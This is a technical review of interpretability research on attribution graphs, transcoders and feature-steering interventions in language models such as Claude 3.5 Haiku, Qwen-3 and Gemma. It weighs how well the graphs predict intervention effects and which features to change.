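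The interventions worked only at the line break, which is partly unsurprising because the features for the planned words are active only there. The injection of "green", a planned word from another poem, is more informative because it could have worked at any token, but it had an effect only at the line break.

To see how general this was, they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines lead up to their last word well. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". Others hardly do, such as the one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

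Most of the new endings don't rhyme with the first line, so the intervention overrode the rhyme instead of giving the model another way to achieve it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. Injection works in a larger share of poems, 70%, so a successful injection probably can't show that the model had a plan to replace in that poem. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence of planning, because it removes something the model had produced by itself.

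### How much the selection matters

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not necessarily in others. They chose the cases from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the graphs gave satisfying insight, and ran the validation experiments only afterward. They describe the resulting sample as biased. For most of the interventions, they also chose the layer with the largest effect.

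The California swap is still a real result, because a wrong graph would be unlikely to lead to "Sacramento" by luck, even after several attempts at different layers. The selection matters for predicting what will happen on a new prompt. On these figures, a new graph will give no satisfying insight about three times out of four. The one in four is the share of graphs that taught the researchers something, which is different from a success rate for steering. Some of those graphs, like the one for 36 + 59, led to interventions with unexpected results.

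Work by others doesn't always test steering. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already traced this skill to particular MLP neurons in 2023, so the graph could be checked against their findings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found features that promote later years, but also a fairly influential one, ranked 14th out of 137, that promotes low numbers, which is wrong for the task. The researchers picked the features by hand and described them without changing any, so their work only partially replicates the maps.

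In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model that accepts images, a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They then suppressed the visual features for Mars and inserted features for Earth, taken from the graph of another picture. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. They show only this example, judged by eye, and give no success rate. A bigger problem is that they ran the experiment on the replacement model. The result shows that the replacement model behaves consistently with its own graph, but the original model might not.

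Yang and colleagues also traced a mistake in which the model gives the answer five when asked about a hand with six fingers. The graph has a path from the visual concept of a hand to the number five. They looked for a feature for six and couldn't find one. They don't report trying to correct the answer, and without one it's hard to see what they would have inserted.

### Planning in open models

A more systematic test would set a rule for choosing features and apply it to every prompt in a dataset. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

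Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's activity isn't enough. To show why, they trained small networks to predict from a model's activity which animal it would introduce in the next sentence of a story. This worked fairly well on some models. But when they replaced the activity those networks had used with activity from a prompt that led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

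The simplest task is to choose between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should produce "an", only because the next word should be "accountant". The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them need "an". Every model did well on the cases that need "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest models always produced "a".

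In the graphs, features for "accountant" feed into features for saying "an". To find such features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked at features active just before the article. They kept a feature if it promoted the planned word, or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They learned what to look for from the graphs, but the rule selects features by what they respond to and promote, without using the graphs' arrows.

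Setting these features to zero where a model had answered correctly lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five where it had answered wrongly raised that probability sharply. This also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. The probability of "a" barely changed in either direction, presumably because a model can get "a" right by default, without planning.

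These experiments have controls that most of the Haiku case studies lack. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those sometimes did harm, but multiplying them didn't help. To test whether "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, they also changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, and multiplying now hurt as often as it helped. So the features for saying "an" seem to carry much of the effect, which matches the arrows in the graph.

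Hanna and Ameisen used a second task to address a possible objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and choosing "an" is just starting to say it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should say "is", because one dog remains. It's much less plausible that "is 1 dog" is a single unit, and the interventions gave similar results. Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use it to choose the verb.

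Changing the planning features had little effect on a third task, in which the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun. The main reason seems to be that the models had few such features to change. This shortage could be specific to Qwen-3, which Hanna and Ameisen think may not be very capable in Spanish. Either way, it limits steering, because researchers can't amplify a feature the model doesn't have.

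The next test used rhyming couplets to see whether these models plan as far ahead as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. According to its graphs, it usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound to rhyme with.

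Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and inserted those of another couplet at seven times their original strength, using values they found by trial and error. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal accuracy. The rhyme features therefore help determine the last word, and the models pass the test for forward planning.

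The test for backward planning was whether the rest of the line prepared for the new rhyme. The steering did change the words in the middle. To find out whether these words suited the new rhyme better, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there, but it did so about equally often on both lines. When they gave the model the steered line but stopped steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

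This test is stricter than reading the new lines and judging whether they lead up to their endings, which is the standard by which the Haiku lines look convincing. The "lone white rabbit" line might well pass the stricter test, but "helpful and green" might not. Qwen-3 may plan less than Haiku does, but comparing them would require running the same test on both models.

Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, features for saying a particular word, such as "night", became active a little before the word itself. When the researchers steered with these features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often. But the effect was sensitive to steering strength, and few outputs made sense while also containing the word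 and adapting the words before it to fit.

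## How well does a graph predict the effect of an intervention?

An attribution graph implies thousands of predictions, because every feature has a calculated influence on later features and on the answer, but a case study tests only a handful, usually the interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions in bulk on their 18-layer research model. The graphs were fairly good at ranking features by how much they matter and at predicting an intervention's effects in the layers soon after it, but poor at predicting its effects many layers later.

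### Measurements on the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which counts every route to the output, best predicted the size of the change, followed by the strength of its direct arrow to the output and then its activation. This suggests that the indirect routes contain real information about the model. It also matters for choosing which features to change (see the next section).

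They also tested how features influence each other. They switched off each feature while clamping its own layer and the next two, and recorded the activations of downstream features. Across the 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect averaged 0.72 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance). In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

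The 0.72 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these effects were almost certain to appear. A direct effect inside the clamped range repeats the calculation that produced the arrow, and the correlation mixes such effects with knock-on effects, which are the real test of the graph. The correlation also doesn't check whether effects have the predicted sign and size, which someone who wants to steer needs to know. If the graph implies that a feature will fall and it rises by the same amount, the prediction counts as a success. And because a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, every effect could be ten times larger than predicted without lowering the score.

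*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a comparable result from a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It traces circuits in the model and compares the influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they may be easier to predict than most.

In Anthropic's last and broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on the residual stream at each layer. They changed an earlier feature, added the vector that a feature detects, or added a vector in a random direction. They consider the first kind of change the closest to the model's normal activity. They froze attention in both models, so the test didn't measure differences in where the two models would attend.

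One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares directions: it is 1 if the two responses point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A value of 0.8 means that they are about 37 degrees apart. If the error is relative to the squared size of the real response, a prediction of exactly the right size but 37 degrees off would have an error of

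1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

So the two figures are consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the response roughly right but its direction somewhat wrong. The 0.8 is also the top of the range for the largest transcoder, whose similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

The errors compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually worse, and its predicted size can become catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number that the next layer divides it by, which limits the change's effect. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it doesn't limit the growth in this way.

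A transcoder that reconstructs the model's activity better doesn't necessarily predict the effects of interventions better. Larger transcoders reconstruct the activity more accurately, and the largest has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. But they seem to predict the direction of a response slightly worse than smaller ones do, and they predict its size worse.

### Why the case studies still work

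Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. But a case study is an easier test, because it checks only whether a group of features goes up or down and whether the answer changes, while the broad test measures the change in the entire stream. If the predicted and real responses are 37 degrees apart, the real response still has a component in the predicted direction that is 80% of its length. The remaining component is at right angles to the prediction, and may land on features that nobody is measuring.

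Researchers can also adjust the interventions in case studies. They change a whole supernode at once, try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect, and raise the strength until something happens. If the graph gets the size of an effect wrong by a factor of five, this procedure won't reveal the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse" and say that a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

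The routes in these graphs are also short, which gives errors fewer steps to build up. On a prompt about capitals, the average route from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. (The model itself may take more steps than either.)

A graph can suggest which feature to steer and in which direction, but researchers have to find the right strength by trial and error. Predictions about distant effects are also less reliable than predictions about nearby ones, even within the same graph. Sometimes the graph is missing the part of the computation that matters, and tuning can't fix that.

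### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this output to the earlier "Sally", but that is almost useless without an explanation of why the model attends to that word. It does so because the word before it is "Aunt", the same as the current word. The graph doesn't show this because it takes the attention pattern as given.

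The gap is more serious when the model has to choose between options. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to the letter B, but doesn't show how it knew that 1945 was right. Looking further, they found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. Someone relying on the graph would have found features for the letter "B", which might force that letter as an answer, but not the features that identify the correct option.

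Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention layer has many heads, each with its own rule for where to look. To score how much one position should draw on another, a head multiplies the stream at the position that is looking (the query side) by a fixed matrix and by the stream at the position it might look at (the key side). Since each stream is approximately a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

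score = sum of a(i) × b(j) × w(i, j), plus terms for biases and errors

Here a(i) is the activation of a feature on the query side, b(j) is the activation of a feature on the key side, and w(i, j) is the head's fixed weight for the pair. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, to show what heads are worth examining.

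On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This allows a kind of intervention that the original graphs don't suggest. Kamath and colleagues weakened and then reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to determine attention, so the information available for copying from that position stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

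They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the heads, they suspect because a later head starts attending when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. A graph's prediction can also fail for this reason, since a graph with fixed attention can't include heads that take over only after an intervention.

The method also helped with the antonym case. When the model is asked for the opposite of "petit" in French, "opposite" features on the query side help determine where the important heads attend. Suppressing those features on the query side made the model answer "petit" or a synonym such as "faible". In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to the "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They report that the experiments validated the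 mechanism.

Their most surprising example is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature, only in the input that determines where these heads attend, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Someone who planned to steer the answer by changing the recalled colour might not have found a recalled colour to change.

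The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model first computes the sum. On the banana question, changing a "No" to a "Yes" took stronger interventions than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each have to find a match before the model answers "Yes", while a single mismatch can be enough for a "No".

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain attention, because positions compete for it. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share drops to 50%, though its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can look up the scores of competing positions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. To make their method work, they also had to build their graphs with sparse autoencoders on the stream instead of transcoders, so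 the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very near the original prompt.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention sparse. On ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the effects between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But the explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

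### What error nodes hide

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku, in scrambled letters and capitals, for an office macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refuses, and features for refusing are active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which have no inputs to trace back. A researcher could still turn the refusal features up or down, but couldn't use the graph to find out what in the request activated them.

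Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter, and is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features. On one example prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. So even in the better of these two graphs, 39% of the influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is lower because losses multiply at each step. If every feature gets a quarter of its input from errors, completeness is 0.75, but over three steps only 0.75³, or 42%, of the influence comes from the prompt.

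Error nodes also make predictions wrong, because the local replacement model treats them as constants. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the error terms are specific to one input. In the invented Dallas graph, an error node contributes 1 to Texas, so the graph predicts that switching Dallas off will leave Texas at 1 and "say Austin" at 2.75. Suppose that contribution was actually a further effect of Dallas that the transcoder missed. Switching Dallas off in the original model would then reduce Texas to 0 and "say Austin" to 2. If the runner-up has a support of 2.5, the graph wrongly predicts that the model will still answer "Austin".

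A graph can also look more complete than it is if the model has changed since the transcoder was trained. *Circuit-Diff* edited one fact in a model's weights and kept the old transcoder. Over 20 trials, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but completeness, the more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved appreciably on prompts about neighbouring facts, so the transcoder failed only where the model had changed.

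The errors are partly predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews work by Engels and colleagues on the errors of sparse autoencoders in Google's Gemma 2 models. A linear formula applied to the model's activity predicted 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error and some of its content. Larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features alone may not fix the worst cases.

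The survey also covers experiments by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from autoencoder features and removed the error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the MLP and attention layers did less harm. This is mildly encouraging for attribution graphs, whose error nodes represent errors in MLP outputs, although a transcoder's errors may behave differently from an autoencoder's. One speculative explanation is that some errors are early versions of features that the model builds over several layers, which a dictionary trained on a single layer may not recognise.

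### Features that matter because they are off

Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 2 by default and −3 from features for a familiar name. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and the graph leaves it out. Switching off the name features raises the "can't answer" feature to 2, and the model may then decline to answer. Halving the name features raises it to 0.5. The graph predicts neither change because it has no node for the "can't answer" feature.

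Ameisen and colleagues expect many future analyses to need pairs of prompts, like the ones about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin that revealed the "can't answer" features. In such an analysis, researchers examine the features active on at least one of the two prompts.

The drawback of using a prompt pair is that someone has to guess the right comparison beforehand, whereas one attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a possible alternative, which is to switch features off one at a time and collect the inactive features that come on in response. This would catch the "can't answer" feature in the example above, but it would miss a feature that either of two separate groups of features can suppress on its own.

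Studying connections over many prompts can also miss some that are needed to predict an intervention. A weight can be calculated between any two features, but most of these weights never affect anything. Researchers can filter them by keeping pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection between them.

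### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

The problems so far are gaps in the graph. A transcoder might also reproduce an MLP layer's output through a different computation, so that the graph shows a clear mechanism that the model doesn't use.

A July 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs a toy example, based on absolute values and repeated data, in which transcoders compute their outputs differently from the model. The note also gives some reason to think that such differences are limited, because transcoders have to match the model one step at a time. Similarly, if two sorting programs have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same program.

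A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective rewards using this freedom to skip intermediate steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

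e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. So i is 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four combinations of inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph based on this transcoder would run straight from the inputs to i, with no arrow from e, f, g or h. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps of the computation.

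An experimenter who changes only the transcoder's own features could confirm a graph that leaves out a real step. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, which makes e, g and i all 1. If we delete e from the real network, i drops to 0, but the graph predicts that i will stay at 1 because it shows i as coming directly from the inputs. If we instead switch off the lookup feature for this combination of inputs, e and g disappear and the real second layer computes an i of 0, as the graph predicts.

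Training favours the shortcut because it incurs a smaller penalty. The penalty on each feature depends on its activation and the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated vector of length √4 = 2, while four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Using one early feature for all four layers therefore roughly halves the penalty, provided that the feature can compute the right output.

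The evidence from real models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in per-layer transcoders with a matched training setup, active features were spread evenly across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily over all layers. These results fit the theory, but they could also partly reflect real features that form early and persist, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture.

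The most concrete case is a passage in the MIT software licence, where Gemma has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders contain features for lists of present-tense verbs. Reversing these features at modest strength changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a made-up licence. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggests that the model simply memorised the text. If they are right, someone using the cross-layer graph would miss a feature that can steer the model.

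The first objection is that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table can be small, while a language model has far too many inputs for a complete one. Second, nobody knows how Gemma continues the licence, so the per-layer transcoders might be the ones showing structure that isn't there. Third, Ameisen and colleagues found that the two types of transcoder predicted the direction of responses about equally well in the 18-layer model, and that errors grew slightly faster over several layers with the largest per-layer transcoders. On that test, the cross-layer transcoder doesn't look generally less faithful.

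Another objection is that skipped steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The researchers could have tested this by giving the toy network values other than 1 and −1. They think faithfulness requires more than correct outputs, because two programs can both multiply correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. This disagreement matters less for steering than it seems, because the two programs will respond differently if someone alters an intermediate result, even if their outputs match on every ordinary input.

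A possible fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for features that write to several layers. In an informal trial on transcoders for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

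### Why matching outputs isn't enough

Newer open transcoders can match their models' outputs much more closely than the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen released for Qwen-3. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on 97.3–98.7% of prompts, and the probabilities were also very close.

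These figures aren't directly comparable with the 50%. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and excluded tokens that the original model predicted confidently. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three narrow tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to update a stored fact, and answering from stored facts. Each prompt ends partway through a fixed format. Mao and colleagues also don't say whether they added the error terms back. Doing so would make a match almost automatic.

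Even a perfect match between predicted and observed effects would not establish which mechanism the model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test based on outputs can only distinguish mechanisms that produce different outputs. Two mechanisms that agree on every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original model. Interventions like the California swap are better evidence because the original model produces the answer, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

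This affects one of Mao and colleagues' conclusions. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, switching off the main features for extracting facts had no detectable effect. They argue that the transcoder can't have caused this, because its outputs match the model's 98.7% of the time. But a transcoder could match the outputs and still divide the computation into the wrong features, so it might be the cause.

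Their steering results also show that output agreement is of little help in predicting the effect of an intervention. They scaled the features that accounted for most of the attribution in extracting and answering, and measured how many facts the system recalled.

| Model size | Output agreement | Recall, unchanged | Features set to zero | Features × 5 | Features × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 84% | 79% | 22% | 87% |
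| 8 billion | 97.3% | 90% | 24% | 93% | 92% |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 92% | 97% | 79% | 96% |

The transcoders for the two smaller models in the table have the same output agreement, but multiplying the features by five slightly improved recall in one model and ruined it in the other. In the largest model, recall rose when Mao and colleagues removed the features. They attribute this to larger models spreading the computation over more features, and conclude that steering works only where a circuit is concentrated and mature.

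## Does the graph pick better features to change than simpler rankings do?

A feature's influence in the graph is a fairly good guide to which features to change when the aim is to remove an answer. In the 18-layer research model, influence predicted the effect of switching a feature off better than activation did. But influence alone is a poor guide for inserting a chosen answer, where knowing what each feature represents helps much more.

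The main evidence comes from *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revision of the 2025 paper on probe prompting. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, each trying to replace one answer with another, like the swap from Texas to California.

### From a graph to labelled groups

Birardi and Paulo start with an attribution graph and keep its most influential features. For the Dallas prompt, this leaves 1,182 features. A language model then writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". They measure every feature on every probe and record which word activates it most.

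Several probes are necessary because a single prompt can be misleading. One feature at layer 20 is labeled "Say (capital)" because on the probes it is active mainly when the next word is "capital", including on the words "the" and "as". On the Dallas prompt alone, it could be mistaken for a feature for "is", because it is active on that word.

Fixed rules sort the features into four types. Some respond to one particular word, and some to a family of related words. Others respond diffusely to a relation, such as one place containing another. The rest are active on small words just before a particular word. Features with the same type and name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, 458 of the 1,182 features are in eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)".

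The labels depend only on which text activates a feature. The graph supplies the list of candidate features, but its arrows don't affect how they are sorted.

### How the swaps work

To swap Texas for California, Birardi and Paulo suppress the supernodes from the Dallas graph with a multiplier of −2 and amplify those from the Oakland graph with a multiplier of 20. They let attention change in response.

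They sort the supernodes for each prompt into three groups: the thing the prompt names (Dallas), the middle step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). For every pair, they try all seven combinations of these groups. If a swap fails at the standard strength, they search for a better one, starting with seven multipliers from 0.1 to 20.

A swap succeeds if one distinctive word of the new answer appears anywhere in a continuation of up to ten tokens. This is lenient. In one success, which replaced a painting by Seurat with one by Monet, the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6%. The controls are scored by the same lenient rule.

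One control uses the layer-matched random sets described earlier, three for each pair. The other consists of the most influential features, added in order until their total influence matches that of the labelled set. This selection does not depend on the labels, so it tests whether the labelled features work merely because they are influential. Both controls include the search over strengths.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Top influence |
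|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features do much better on the first three questions. On paintings, the top-influence control covers only 56 of the pairs, and the difference on those isn't statistically significant. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on state capitals and applied them unchanged to the other questions, so the result for books isn't due to tuning on books. But the 90 book pairs come from only ten characters, so that result is less certain than it would be with 90 independent pairs.

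Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. One table gives single random sets a 4.6% success rate on state capitals, but the reported rate for the best of three such sets is 0.7%, which is impossible if both were scored the same way. Another table gives the labelled features 50.0% on products instead of the 41.7% reported elsewhere. These discrepancies are too small to change which method performs best.

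Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic labels with human ones. Someone had already grouped features in the Dallas graph by hand, so they made Dallas the target and tried to redirect each of the other 49 states to "Austin". The swaps worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups, and six with the best top-influence set, which had 100 features. When they shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features, and so amplified different features, none of the swaps worked.

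The human set amplified four features on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic set, and usually worked at lower strength. This suggests that many features in the automatic set are unnecessary. However, the experiment used human labels only for the features it inserted, and always took the features it suppressed from the automatic groups.

### Removing an answer is easy

The random sets almost never produced the intended answer, but they usually removed the original one (in 74–88% of swaps at the standard strength, depending on the question). For books, products and paintings, they removed the original answer more often than the labelled features did.

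So losing an answer is weak evidence that the experimenter found the right features, at least when the intervention also amplifies many features by a factor of 20. A gentler ablation may be more selective.

### What the best of seven hides

In 72.8% of pairs, at least one of the seven combinations works. This is a reasonable measure of whether some intervention on these features can produce the new answer, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose one intervention in advance. The table gives the success rates at the standard strength.

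| Question | Named thing only | Middle step only | Answer only | Middle step and answer | All three | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% | 69.8% |
| Books | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 76.7% |
| Products | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Always changing the state and the capital would succeed on 43.6% of pairs. Most of the gain over this comes from choosing the best combination for each pair, which raises the success rate to 69.8%. The strength search adds only three more percentage points.

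The labelled features also had more chances to succeed than the controls, because the top-influence sets had no groups to combine. A fairer comparison always changes all three groups of labelled features together and still searches over strengths. The labelled features' success rates are then 43.1% for capitals, 15.6% for books, 25.8% for products and 11.1% for paintings. These rates are lower than the headline figures, but still well above those of the top-influence features for capitals and products.

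### The reasoning step or the answer?

Amplifying features that promote "Sacramento" can make a model output "Sacramento" without changing how it reasons. Changing the features that represent the U.S. state is a better test of whether an intervention steers the model's reasoning, because the model still has to derive the capital from the new state.

Changing the middle step alone redirected the answer in 24.1% of the capital swaps and 63.3% of the book swaps. For books, adding the author features raised the success rate by only 3.4 points. This is good evidence that changing the book often changes the rest of the computation. A Hunger Games feature may partly promote "Suzanne" directly, but the experimenter didn't need to amplify the author features.

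For products, the answer features mattered more. Changing only the company succeeded in 9.1% of swaps, compared with 34.1% when the researchers also changed the founder. In one failed swap, they tried to redirect a question about Windows to the founder of Oculus, but the model favoured "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset. The company features seemed to represent the product, so amplifying them produced the product's name instead of the founder's. Similarly, inserting Kansas features sometimes produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

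The paper doesn't report which combination won for each pair in enough detail to show how much of the 72.8% depends on answer features. Birardi and Paulo give overall averages of 28.5% for the middle step alone and 24.7% for the answer alone, but the rates in the table average 24.4% and 13.3%.

Surprisingly, replacing the city features, such as Dallas with Oakland, succeeded in only 8.3% of swaps, even though the graph implies that this should also change the later steps. Changing the city features along with the other two groups worked worse than changing those two groups alone. Birardi and Paulo think that the city features represent what the model has read, while the others represent what it should produce. Large changes may also disrupt the model before the effect reaches the answer. Either way, someone who used the graph to choose the earliest step would usually choose badly.

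The strength of the change matters for a similar reason. When the researchers used the standard multiplier of 20 to insert Oklahoma, the model often began with a fragment of computer code. Lowering the multiplier to 5 fixed 37 of 42 such swaps. Raising it to 50, 100 or 200 fixed none of 80 swaps that had narrowly failed.

### What did the graph add?

An earlier version of the Dallas experiment suggests that the graph can help in choosing features, despite the result of the top-influence control. That version mistakenly let the top-influence sets use the labels, so the researchers could try different combinations of groups. With the labels, the sets of 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without them.

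Birardi and Paulo rightly exclude the earlier figures from their test of the labels, but those figures are the most informative in the paper about what the graph adds. Once the labels were available, 200 of the influential features did as well as the full automatic set, so the influential features included the right ones. The ranking, however, couldn't separate the features to amplify from the rest.

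The reason is probably that a feature can strongly influence an answer without distinguishing it from other answers. In the invented Dallas graph, "capital" provides a third of the input to "say Austin", and it would contribute similarly to "say Sacramento" in a graph for Oakland, so turning it up promotes both answers. The real graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 119 features that have the same role in both, and these features carry about half of the influence in each graph.

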